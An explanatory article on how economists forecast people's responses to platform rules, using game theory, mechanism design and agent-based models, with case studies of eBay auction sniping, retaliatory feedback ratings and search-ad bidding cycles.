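# Forecasting how people respond to platform rules: game theory, mechanism design and agent-based models

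## How economists forecast the response to a new rule

Companies that run marketplaces, ride-hailing apps, auctions and social networks set rules for their users, such as what a ride costs, which posts go to the top of a feed, and how much a song earns per play. When a company changes a rule, people change what they do, often with results the company didn't want. Economists try to predict the response, mainly with three tools. In game theory, they work out each participant's best reply to a rule, given what everyone else is doing. In mechanism design, they start from the behaviour they want and look for a rule that gives people an incentive to behave that way. In agent-based models, they simulate many individual decision-makers on a computer, each following its own decision rule and adjusting as it goes.

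Extrapolating from past data is simple and often works well for ordinary forecasting, but when a rule changes, the data record what people did under the old rule. Suppose that reviewers on a marketplace have always written for nothing, and that products with many reviews sell better. The marketplace might conclude that it should pay for more reviews. But under the old rule hardly anybody had a reason to write a fake one. Once the marketplace starts paying, some people will write fake reviews, buyers will trust reviews less, and the link between reviews and sales will weaken or vanish. Economists call this kind of response gaming, which means collecting the reward a rule offers without delivering what the rule-setter wanted to encourage.

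### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, met the problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer policy by targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had picked. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls Britain's experience with the new approach to monetary management it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". The text reprints a paper from a Sydney conference in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976. Goodhart commented there that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and *Goodhart's Law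 and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still states the law in those words. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an entry reposted by a central-banking blog, that he meant it as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated the law in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied a theory. He was writing about the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. The equations in such a model summarise people's decisions, such as how much to consume or invest. People decide in the light of what they expect, policy is part of what they expect, and so a new policy changes the equations themselves. One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment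 to be low when inflation is high. In his model a firm sees its own price rise and cannot tell at once whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are going up. It produces somewhat more in case demand has grown. Output therefore responds only to the inflation that firms did not expect:

output = trend + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If firms expect 2% inflation and get 4%, output rises above trend. A statistician who studies years in which average inflation was steady will find a stable trade-off between inflation and output, which a government could apparently exploit. But if the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, firms come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to trend.

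Lucas granted that the same models were good at short-term forecasting, but argued that this success is no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. To predict that, a forecaster has to know how behaviour depends on the rule, and Lucas thought economists could estimate this only where people understand the rule they are living under. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence". A platform that publishes its fee formula meets this condition much better than one that keeps its ranking formula secret.

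### Game theory

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. To model one, an economist lists the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, meaning what each player ends up with under every combination of actions. A player's best response is the choice that serves them best, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium, often just called an equilibrium, is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The economist forecasts that people will end up at an equilibrium of the game the new rule creates.

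Take an invented marketplace that pays its sellers $2 for each review they write of a product on the site. An honest review costs the writer $1.20 in time and effort, and a fake costs $0.50. The marketplace catches a fake with probability p. The faker then earns nothing and owes a $10 fine. The expected profit from a fake, in dollars, is

(1 − p) × 2 − p × 10 − 0.50 = 1.50 − 12p

which reaches zero at p = 12.5%. An honest review earns a sure $0.80, so for a seller who is able to write one, honesty already pays better once p is above about 5.8%. Sellers who have never used the product can only fake or stay out.

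| Chance that the marketplace catches a fake | Expected profit from a fake | Best choice for a seller who knows the product | Best choice for a seller who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.26 | fake | fake |
| 5% | $0.90 | fake | fake |
| 10% | $0.30 | honest review | fake |
| 15% | −$0.30 | honest review | no review |

So far this is barely a game, because no seller's profit depends on what other sellers do. It becomes one if the marketplace has a limited number of staff to look for fakes. Suppose 1,000 sellers each write one review a week, which can be honest or fake, and the staff can catch at most 50 fakes a week. If everybody fakes, the chance of getting caught is 5% and a fake earns $0.90 on average. An honest review earns $0.80, so nobody gains by switching. If nobody fakes, the staff are sure to catch the first seller who tries, and that seller loses $10.50. Both situations are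 equilibria. Above about 857 fakes a week, the chance of getting caught falls below 5.8% and a fake earns more than an honest review.

The analysis here gives two forecasts and no way to choose between them, which is common. It also depends on numbers the marketplace may not know. If sellers find a template that cuts the cost of a fake to five cents, for example, faking stays profitable until p reaches 16.25%, so the 13% that the marketplace had considered safe would be too low.

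Some games are easier to forecast because a player has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. Auctions are the standard example. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction. Suppose Ana and Ben bid in a second-price auction for a lamp that is worth $10 to Ana.

If Ben bids $7, a bid of $10 wins Ana the lamp for $7, a gain of $3. Any other bid above $7 would give her the same gain, and any bid below $7 would give her nothing. If Ben bids $12, a bid of $10 loses and she gains nothing, but to win she would have to bid more than $12 and pay $12 for a lamp worth $10 to her. Because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, she can never do better than to bid her true value of $10, and she doesn't need to predict what Ben will bid.

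In a first-price auction, a bid of $10 could never earn her anything. She has to bid less, which economists call bid shading, and how much less depends on what she expects Ben to bid. If she expects $7, her best bid is a little over $7, and if she expects $4, it is a little over $4. Under textbook conditions, the seller of the lamp earns the same revenue on average from either format, a result called revenue equivalence. But forecasting bids in the first-price auction, unlike in the other format, requires modeling what bidders believe about one another.

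### Mechanism design

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions or reports into outcomes and payments. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published for the Nobel prize he shared, compares a mechanism to a machine that takes in everybody's messages, true or false, and produces a result. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest or intended behaviour is also the behaviour that serves participants best. Hurwicz's 1972 definition required honesty to be a dominant strategy, as it is in the second-price auction. Later theorists often required only that honesty be best on average, provided the others are honest too. Designers usually add a participation constraint, which requires that nobody be worse off for taking part.

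The designer needs the same inputs as the game theorist, plus a goal and a list of the things in the rule that can change. In the review marketplace these are the detection rate p, the fine F and the payment w. A fake now earns w − 0.50 − p(w + F) on average, so faking stops paying when

p = (w − 0.50) / (w + F)

and the participation constraint for honest reviewers is w ≥ 1.20.

| Payment | Fine | Detection rate at which faking stops paying |
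|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $10 | 12.5% |
| $3.00 | $10 | 19.2% |
| $1.20 | $10 | 6.25% |
| $2.00 | $20 | 6.8% |
| $2.00 | none | 75% |

A higher payment attracts both honest and fake reviews, so it has to come with better detection. A payment of $1.20 needs only half the detection, but honest reviewers then just break even and few will bother. Doubling the fine has two weaknesses that the simple model leaves out, though it looks like the cheapest fix. If fakers can abandon their accounts without paying, the fine is effectively zero and the marketplace has to catch three fakes in four to deter them. And if the staff also flag honest reviews by mistake, with probability q, an honest review earns 0.80 − 12q under the $10 fine and 0.80 − 22q under the $20 fine. With a $20 fine, honest reviewers lose money at an error rate of 4%.

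Designers cannot try every possible mechanism, but the revelation principle narrows the search. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism with the same outcome. "Direct" means that people simply report their private information, and "incentive-compatible" means that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. To see why the principle holds, suppose that in some first-price auction the equilibrium is for everyone to bid half of what the object is worth to them. Now suppose that people instead report what the object is worth to them, and the auctioneer bids half of that on their behalf. A bidder who lies gets what they would have got by making a different bid in the original auction, and in equilibrium no other bid was better. So nobody gains by lying, and the outcome is the same. Designers can therefore look for the best rule among incentive-compatible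 direct mechanisms, then translate it into something more practical.

The revelation principle guarantees that the new mechanism reproduces one equilibrium of the old one, but the Academy's survey notes that it may also have other, worse equilibria, which matters for forecasting. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives a simple example in which two people each hold a private 0 or 1 and report it. Each cares only about doing the same as the other, so both telling the truth is one equilibrium and both lying is another. A mechanism that offers one additional message removes the lying equilibrium, and no direct mechanism can do as well. More generally, Whitmeyer proves that designers can rely on the revelation principle in every environment only if they assume that people will play the equilibrium the designer likes best. A marketplace that catches 50 fakes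 a week and has two equilibria should not assume that. Whitmeyer also shows that designers who can pay and charge freely can, under certain conditions, adjust the payments to make honesty the only equilibrium at almost no loss, but he puts no upper limit on how large those payments may need to be.

The classic proof also assumes that lying is free. On platforms it often costs something, because the "report" is a record of behaviour that people have to fake piece by piece. Suppose a marketplace gives a badge worth $45 to sellers with 100 recorded sales. Reliable sellers have 90 real sales, unreliable ones have 50, and a fake sale costs $1. Reliable sellers will spend $10 on 10 fake sales to get the badge, but unreliable ones won't spend $50. Only reliable sellers get the badge, although all of them have cheated a little. If the marketplace lowered the threshold to 90 so that reliable sellers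 could qualify honestly, unreliable sellers would need only 40 fake sales. They would spend $40 to get the $45 badge, and it would no longer distinguish reliable sellers from unreliable ones.

This is why Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, point to work in which the revelation principle fails for decision rules of this kind. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) argues that the principle does carry over to costly misreporting. The two positions are compatible because, in the second, people truthfully report their type to the mechanism, which then recommends the score each type should produce, including any padding. People are honest with the designer, but the record itself may still contain fakes.

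A designer can also accept some gaming and correct for it. Hennessy and Goodhart analyse a statistician who publishes a scoring formula knowing that people will respond to it. Suppose the score rises by b points for each unit of some measured behaviour, a point is worth a dollar, and inflating the measure by an amount a costs a person c × a²/2. The best response is to inflate by b/c, which adds b²/c points to the score. With b = 2 and c = 4, everyone inflates the measure by half a unit and gains one point, so the statistician can take one point off everyone. The correction is exact because everyone faces the same known cost. Where costs differ from person to person, somebody has to measure them, as Björkegren and colleagues did in a field experiment in Kenya (a randomised test on real participants in their ordinary setting).

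### Agent-based models

Game theory and mechanism design identify a resting point, but they don't show how people get there or guarantee that they will. To build an agent-based model, an economist specifies the individual decision-makers, who may all differ, what each of them does at the start, whom they observe or trade with, and a learning rule by which they change their behaviour. The computer then simulates the situation round by round and produces a history of how the whole group behaves, or many histories if the modeller runs the program repeatedly. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) argues for the method on the grounds that the simulation changes over time, agents can differ and react to one another, and patterns emerge that nobody wrote into the program.

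In the review marketplace the difference can be drastic. Let the detection rate be 20%, well above both thresholds, so that a fake loses $0.90 on average and the equilibrium forecast is no faking at all. Now suppose sellers do not calculate. Each week every seller looks at their own profit and that of two others picked at random, and next week copies whichever of the three earned most. A faker who got away with it made $1.50, an honest reviewer made $0.80, and a faker whom the staff caught lost $10.50. Any seller who sees a successful faker will therefore copy the fake. If a share x of sellers fakes this week, next week's share is on average

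1 − (1 − 0.8x)³ + (0.2x)³

that is, the chance that at least one of the three got away with a fake, plus the small chance that all three are fakers whom the staff caught. Start with 1% of sellers faking. The share goes to 2.4% after one week, then 5.6%, 12.9%, 27.8% and 53%, and after seven weeks it is 96%. Faking takes over although it loses money, because sellers copy the week's winners and pay no attention to the losers.

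All of this follows from the learning rule. If sellers compared average earnings over a year, they would see that fakers lose money, and faking would die out. Sellers who lose $0.90 a week also might not carry on for long, and a better model would let them quit. The game theorist's assumption that people find their best response is strong, but it is a single assumption that leaves the modeller little freedom. An agent-based modeller chooses among many learning rules and can get many different answers.

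Modellers constrain their choices through calibration, which sets a model's parameters so that it reproduces data already observed, and validation, which checks the model against data that nobody used to build it. Agent-based models of financial markets have reproduced observed data fairly well. *Robust Time Series Causal Discovery for Agent-Based Model Validation* (2024) describes traders who each adapt to market conditions, with price movements emerging from simple rules. Models of this type have matched real markets in how price changes are distributed and how volatility persists.

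A model that matches past behaviour is still open to Lucas's objection, because a learning rule fitted to behaviour under the old platform rule may be wrong under the new one. For example, in a marketplace where nobody has yet tried a fake review, sellers who copy the week's most successful seller and sellers who compare yearly averages all keep writing honest reviews, so a modeller cannot tell from the old data which learning rule they follow.

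## eBay: auction deadlines and mutual ratings

Around 2000, eBay and Amazon both ran online auctions under nearly the same rules. A bidder entered the most they were willing to pay, and the site bid on their behalf, going only a small step above the next-highest bidder's maximum. The winner therefore paid roughly the second-highest bid, as in a second-price auction. eBay's auctions closed at a fixed time, usually after several days, but on Amazon a bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

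eBay advised people to enter their true maximum early and let the automatic bidding do the rest. Many waited until the last seconds instead, a habit called sniping, and some bought software to do it for them.

### Why it can pay to bid late

Suppose Ana and Ben are again bidding for a lamp, which is worth $10 to Ana. Ben would pay up to $12, but he doesn't understand the automatic bidding. He starts with the minimum bid of $1, and whenever somebody overtakes him he raises his bid by just enough to lead again. The smallest allowed step is 25 cents. If Ana enters $10 three days before the end, Ben keeps raising until he passes $10, and she gets nothing. If she enters $10 in the last seconds, Ben has no time to respond and she wins the lamp for $1.25, a gain of $8.75. Late bids sometimes fail to arrive, but even if hers has only an 80% chance of getting through, she gains $7 on average. On Amazon,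 her late bid would extend the auction and Ben would have time to outbid her, so she would risk losing her bid for no advantage.

So eBay's advice was not always good. Ockenfels and Roth (2006) prove in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions* that bidders on eBay have no dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other bidders do, although they would have one in a sealed second-price auction. It is best to wait against somebody like Ben, but to bid early against somebody who never bids, because an early bid is certain to arrive.

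Bidders can gain by waiting even if they all understand the system. In *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) describe an auction in which the object is worth $10 to one bidder and $6 to the other, and each late bid has an 80% chance of arriving. Both bidders wait until the last moment, then bid their true values. The example here leaves out the 25-cent bid increment.

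| Which late bids arrive | Chance | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | $4 | $0 |
| Only Ana's | 16% | $9 | $0 |
| Only Ben's | 16% | $0 | $5 |
| Neither | 4% | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $4.00 | $0.80 |

If either Ana or Ben bids early, the other immediately bids their true value. Ana then wins at $6 and gains $4, and Ben gains nothing. Neither can do better by bidding early, so waiting is an equilibrium. Waiting lowers the seller's average revenue from $6 to $4.16. But everyone bidding early is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't predict which will occur. On Amazon, under a mild extra assumption, no equilibrium includes late bids.

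Experts have a further reason to wait. An antiques dealer who bids early tells everyone else that the piece is genuine.

### Comparing the two sites

Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, collected data on 480 auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000, taking 120 computer auctions and 120 antiques auctions from each of eBay and Amazon. For Amazon, they measured the time of each bid against the deadline that would have applied without that bid and any later ones.

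| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Computer auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the last minute | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |
| Auctions with a bid in the last ten seconds | 29 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

People might also bid late because they procrastinate or because search pages list the auctions ending soonest first, but those reasons apply equally on eBay and Amazon. Late bidding differed between antiques and computers on eBay but not on Amazon, which fits the idea that experts were hiding what they knew. People with more completed trades bid later on eBay and, with weaker statistical support, earlier on Amazon.

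Roth and Ockenfels also sent a questionnaire to 368 eBay users who had bid in the last minute, and a fifth replied. Of those who replied, 91% said they usually planned to bid late, most of them to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. Bidding late was also risky, since 86% had at least once started a bid that didn't arrive before the close.

The main weakness of the comparison is that people chose which site to use. eBay was much bigger, with about ten times as many listings in the computer category, and it may have attracted different buyers and sellers. Ariely and colleagues removed this problem in the laboratory by assigning participants to auction rules at random. Each auction had two bidders, and each bidder received a private value between $6 and $10. The experimenters paid the winner that value in cash, minus the price. Bidders always had time to respond to each other in the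 early stage, and then they had one last chance to bid. In one eBay version, a last bid got through 80% of the time, in line with the risk suggested by the survey. In another, it always got through. In the Amazon version, a last bid got through 80% of the time and, when it did, reopened the bidding.

At the start, about 40% of bidders bid in the last stage under all three rules. By the eighteenth auction, the share had fallen to about 10% under the Amazon rule. Under the eBay rule, it had risen to 50% when late bids were unreliable and 80% when they were reliable.

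Bidders sniped more in the eBay version where every bid arrived than in the one where late bids could go missing. This suggests that they were mostly exploiting opponents who, like Ben in the first example, raised their bids step by step. If they had been waiting in order to keep prices down together, as in the table with Ana and Ben, they would have sniped only where bids could go missing, because the gain from waiting together depends on some bids being lost.

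The Amazon rule also gave slightly higher revenue, and the bidder with the higher value won slightly more often. Ariely and colleagues warn that these results may not hold on the real sites, where the ending rule may affect how many people bid. The theory and the experiment explained a difference that already existed, whereas economists tested a change to eBay's ratings before the company introduced it worldwide.

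### Why buyers kept quiet

After each sale on eBay, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay published each rating immediately, so whoever rated second could return a positive rating or retaliate for a negative one. The seller had most of the opportunities to cheat, because the buyer paid first and then had to hope that the goods would arrive as described.

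Consider a buyer who has received a broken camera. Suppose it is worth w dollars to them to warn others, that the seller answers a complaint with a negative rating with probability q, and that such a rating does the buyer h dollars of harm. A complaint is worth

w − q × h

and silence is worth zero. In eBay data from 2007, when very dissatisfied buyers left an open negative rating, sellers retaliated 47% of the time. If the harm is $5, a buyer will complain only if the warning is worth more than $2.35 to them. Many buyers did have something to lose, since about 65% of eBay's traders both bought and sold and had a single score for both. The true risk may even have been higher than 47%, if buyers complained mainly when they thought they could get away with it.

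Retaliating takes a seller a few seconds and discourages later buyers, who can see it in the seller's history, from complaining. The threat is therefore believable, and sellers rarely have to carry it out, but it has a large effect on the scores. Suppose a careful seller disappoints 2 buyers in 100, a careless one disappoints 20, and all satisfied buyers leave a positive rating. If all disappointed buyers complain, the sellers' positive shares are 98% and 80%. If only one in ten complains, the shares are 99.8% and 97.6%, and a newcomer could easily take both sellers for good ones.

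Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, looked for this pattern in about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%. When both left bad ratings, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after the buyer's rating if it was negative, and 2.98 days after if it was positive. The correlation between the two ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

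A bad sale may annoy both sides, which would produce some agreement between their ratings without any retaliation, but it would not explain why the agreement depends so strongly on who rates second. Bolton and colleagues also cite an estimate by Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of eBay sales. In the samples from the United States and Germany, fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings were not positive.

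### Testing two repairs in the laboratory

Bolton and colleagues advised eBay on the reform, under an agreement that let them publish most of the site's data. They compared two proposals. The first would hide both ratings until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. The second would keep the open ratings and add a detailed rating that only buyers could give and sellers could not trace. Either would make q in the formula close to zero.

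But returning favours also put many good sales on record, because sellers often rated a buyer first, or promised to, in order to get a positive rating back. Hiding ratings would remove this incentive. The evidence from other sites was mixed. When RentACoder, a marketplace for programming jobs, hid its ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, and programmers received fewer ratings. On eBay's Brazilian site, which had hidden ratings, participation was high and nearly 19% of buyers' ratings were not positive, but that could just as well reflect Brazil's postal service as its rating rule.

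In April 2007 the researchers brought 192 students into a laboratory in Cologne for 60 rounds of trading. In each round three buyers bid for a good, and the seller, after seeing the price, chose the quality to deliver, from 0% to 100%. Higher quality cost the seller more. Buyers and sellers paid a small fee to leave a rating. The computer transferred the payment for the good automatically, so buyers could not cheat, and any negative rating from a seller could only be retaliation. Each student traded under only one rating system.

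| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus buyers' detailed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that the buyer rated | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sales that the seller rated | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Correlation between the two open or hidden ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Chance of at least 90% quality from a seller with a score of 10 | about 50% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Gains from trade, compared with open ratings | | 16% higher | 27% higher |

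Under both new systems, buyers became stricter, mainly about goods of middling quality, and scores became more informative. Buyers could profitably trust a seller with a score of 1, compared with 6 under the old system. Prices and quality also rose. The improvement in gains from trade was statistically significant only for the added detailed rating, and the 16% improvement with hidden ratings could easily be chance. Because the detailed rating also kept up the number of ratings, Bolton and colleagues judged it the better option.

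The detailed rating had a five-point scale and the ordinary one had three points, so some of the detailed rating's advantage might have come from its finer scale. The researchers checked by converting its answers to a three-point scale. They found that both the finer scale and the protection from retaliation mattered.

### What eBay changed

eBay had started to try out the detailed ratings in some countries in March 2007, a month before the laboratory sessions, and introduced them worldwide in May. Buyers could give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping time and shipping charges. Sellers saw only averages, and only after ten ratings.

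The open ratings hardly changed, but buyers used the new detailed ratings to express criticism they had been withholding. Most sellers had a perfect open record, but very few had a perfect five-star average. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed rating still left a positive open rating, and sellers retaliated against these buyers in 0.4% of cases. Listings by sellers with good detailed ratings became more likely to sell, and listings by sellers with poor ones became less likely to sell. This result matters most for trade, but eBay asked the researchers to keep the figures confidential, so readers cannot compare its size with the 27% found in the laboratory.

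In spring 2008 eBay went further and allowed sellers to leave only positive ratings. Economists who compared sellers before and after a change that made it easier for buyers to complain found that buyers became significantly more satisfied, while sellers left the market at the same rate as before. The most likely explanation is that the sellers who stayed took more care. The Cologne experiment could not test the alternative, that bad sellers would leave, because the researchers assigned the roles and nobody could quit.

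After the 2008 change, sellers could no longer warn one another about buyers who didn't pay or who threatened a bad rating to get extras. Scores also remained inflated. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, in *Engineering cooperation*, cite a 2015 study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis in which eBay traders had 99.3% positive ratings on average. Fear of retaliation was evidently only one reason people withheld negative ratings. Another may be that they go easy on a trader when they are unsure who was at fault.

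In 2014 Airbnb, the home-rental site, tested hidden ratings on its users in a randomised experiment, which Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz reported in 2021. Some hosts and guests could see each other's reviews only after both had written one or the review period had ended. These users retaliated less and returned fewer favours, and ratings fell somewhat, as the Cologne results would suggest. But they wrote more reviews, whereas the students had written fewer. One explanation is curiosity, since a guest who wanted to read the host's review quickly had to write one. The students had no such reason to write. Fradkin and his co-authors found no sign that the better information helped guests avoid bad listings.

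### Taking a rating back

From 2004 to 2008, eBay also let a buyer and a seller agree to withdraw their ratings of each other, to encourage sellers to put things right after a bad sale. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2018) showed in *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* that the option instead made disputes worse.

Suppose a seller ships junk and the buyer leaves a negative rating. If the seller hasn't left one in return, the buyer will agree to withdraw theirs only if the seller fixes the problem. If the seller has, a buyer who cares only about their own score will agree to withdraw both ratings even if the seller has done nothing. A seller who expects this can ship junk, leave a negative rating whatever the buyer does, and then offer to withdraw it if the buyer does the same. In 2007 a columnist writing for online sellers advised those who had received a negative rating to leave one in response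 before phoning the buyer, because "It gives you leverage in further negotiations".

*Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, covers 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007. Sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for a withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for sellers who had left no rating, but they did not succeed more often. Buyers seem to have been angrier and less calculating than the model assumed, and some preferred to keep a negative rating on their own record rather than let the seller off.

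In a laboratory market where both buyers and sellers could cheat, the option reduced the share of trades in which buyers paid from 80% to 57%, and the average quality sellers delivered from 43% to 33%. In a market where only sellers could cheat and only buyers gave ratings, the option made little difference.

eBay abolished mutual withdrawal in 2008, and soon afterwards let sellers ask buyers to revise a rating, for at most five in every thousand ratings they received. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets*, tested a smaller repair. Both traders first vote on whether to allow revisions, and then each decides alone whether to change the rating they gave. A trader can no longer clean up their own record by agreeing to clean up the other's.

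| | No withdrawal | Both must agree to withdraw | Each decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' initial payments, compared with no withdrawal | | 20 points lower | 11 points higher |
| Sellers who delivered nothing and still ended with a positive rating | 8% | 49% | close to 8% |

Letting each trader decide alone worked better than having no withdrawal at all, at least for payments, although the simple theory predicted they would work equally well. The researchers' explanation is that buyers and sellers often disagree about what quality deserves a positive rating, and that a second chance helps each find out what the other expects. The model had assumed that everyone shared the same standard. Consistent with the researchers' explanation, traders' profits varied less from round to round.

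By the time of the 2023 paper, every marketplace in the researchers' original survey that had used mutual withdrawal had dropped it. This agrees with the laboratory results, though the researchers don't know why each company made the change.

### How far the laboratory can stand in for eBay

The students in the 2007 experiment earned €17.55 on average for up to two hours, so a bad rating cost them very little, whereas it could threaten a full-time eBay seller's living. Under the open system, 44% of the students' ratings of sellers were negative, compared with one or two percent on eBay. The laboratory figure would not have helped a company predict how many complaints to expect after the reform.

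The researchers wanted to measure the difference between one rule and another, so the gap in levels matters less. The students behaved like eBay's traders in the respects that counted, with sellers waiting for the buyer to rate first and then responding in kind. In the auction study, bidders in the laboratory and on the websites changed their behaviour in the same direction as they gained experience. Roth and Ockenfels point out that the laboratory alone would not have settled the question. Students who have to stay until the end of a session lose nothing by bidding late, and a critic could have said that people at home have other things to do. The website data counter that objection, and the experiment counters another, that eBay and Amazon had different customers.

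Bolton and colleagues list several ways the simplifications could still bias the comparison between rules. Their hidden-rating system gave dishonest sellers no chance to delay a bad rating until the deadline and cheat others in the meantime, so it may have worked better than it would on a real site. All the students took turns as sellers, so they cared about their scores. Some eBay buyers never sell and have less to fear from retaliation, so the reform would help them less. The students also saw the detailed ratings on the auction page, while eBay put them one click away.

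Higher stakes would probably have the most effect on attempts to game the rules. The students could only choose from the actions on the screen, but a seller with a business to protect can phone the buyer, open a new account or look for a trick nobody has thought of yet. The withdrawal experiment could measure the damage from strategic negative ratings because eBay sellers were already using them, so the researchers knew to include them.

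## Advertising auctions: what bidders pay when they win

Unlike a bidder on eBay, who competes once for a particular lamp, advertisers on a search engine compete all day for the same few positions, mostly against the same rivals, and can change their bids at any time. Search engines moved from a first-price rule to a form of second-price rule in the early 2000s. Between about 2017 and 2019, many exchanges that sell display ads, such as website banners, switched from second-price to first-price auctions.

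### Search ads and the bidding sawtooth

In 1997 Overture, then called GoTo and later part of Yahoo, began selling search ads by auction. Advertisers bid on a keyword such as "Hawaii", and their ads appeared on the results page in order of the bids. Advertisers paid their own bid for each click. Until then, websites had sold most ads through negotiated contracts worth at least a few thousand dollars a month, so the auction let in many smaller advertisers.

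Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz use an example in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* to show why the bids never settled. A page has two ad positions. The top one brings 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100. A click is worth $10 to Ana, $4 to Ben and $2 to Cleo. Cleo bids $2.00, so Ben bids $2.01 to be sure of a position, and Ana needs to bid only $2.02 to get the top one. Ben can then take the top position by bidding $2.03, Ana answers with $2.04, and so on.

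Ben stops outbidding Ana when the top position would earn him less than the lower one. At a price of p, the top position earns him 200 × (4 − p) dollars an hour. The lower position earns him 100 × 1.99 = $199 an hour at a bid of $2.01. Once Ana bids $3.00, he would have to bid $3.01 for the top position and would earn only $198, so he drops back to $2.01. Ana then cuts her bid to $2.02, and the bids start rising again.

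No set of fixed bids is an equilibrium here. If the leader is more than a cent ahead, they can save money by bidding less. If the leader is exactly a cent ahead, the runner-up gains by either outbidding them or lowering their own bid to a cent above Cleo's. If the runner-up bids lower, the leader can then do the same.

Advertisers soon left the work of adjusting bids to software. They told Overture's automatic bidding tool the most they would pay for a click, and it raised the bid a cent at a time to get the best position within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever it could without losing the position. When two advertisers both used such software, their bids rose slowly and dropped suddenly in a sawtooth pattern.

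Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, used Yahoo data on every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. They found the sawtooth bidding pattern for most keywords, most of the time. Because of this pattern, the advertiser who valued the top position most held it only about half the time.

The cycle could also cost Overture money. Suppose there is only one position, a click is worth $0.80 to one advertiser and $0.60 to the other, and the minimum bid is $0.05. Bids climb from $0.05 to $0.60, then drop back to $0.05 and climb again, so the average price is about $0.33. A second-price auction with truthful bids would bring in $0.60 every time.

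Differences in bidding speed could make things worse. If Ana has fast software while Ben and Cleo change their bids once a day, Ben knows that Ana will immediately beat any higher bid he can afford. Raising his bid would only make him pay more for the same lower position, so he stays at $2.01 and Ana pays $2.02. Edelman and colleagues point out that neither amount would change even if clicks were worth far more to both Ana and Ben.

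### How much the cycles cost Overture

To estimate the loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's auction with one whose bids they could predict, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG). VCG charges each winner for the harm their presence does to the other bidders. In the example, if Ana were absent, Ben would move up and gain 100 clicks worth $400 to him, and Cleo would get 100 clicks worth $200 to her. Ana therefore pays $600 an hour. Ben keeps only Cleo out, so he pays $200. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy under VCG, so a forecaster who knows what clicks are worth to each advertiser can predict the bids.

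Edelman and Ostrovsky used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as an estimate of what a click was worth to that advertiser. On that basis, VCG would have earned 7% to 9% more than Overture's rule on popular keywords (those averaging at least ten bidders), but about a third less across all keywords.

They consider the popular keywords the better guide because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing. They also point out that their method understates what VCG would have earned, because an advertiser's highest bid can be well below what a click is worth to them. For example, a click is worth $4 to Ben, but he always bids less than $3.00. Still, in the data, Overture lost revenue only on its busier keywords.

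### The generalised second-price rule

Google introduced a different rule, the generalised second-price auction, with its AdWords Select system in February 2002, and Overture later adopted a version of it. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one position below, plus a minimum step of usually one cent, which the examples here leave out. The leader no longer gains by cutting their bid to just above the runner-up's, because they already pay that price. Google also ranked ads by each bid multiplied by a quality score, which was based partly on how often users clicked on the ad.

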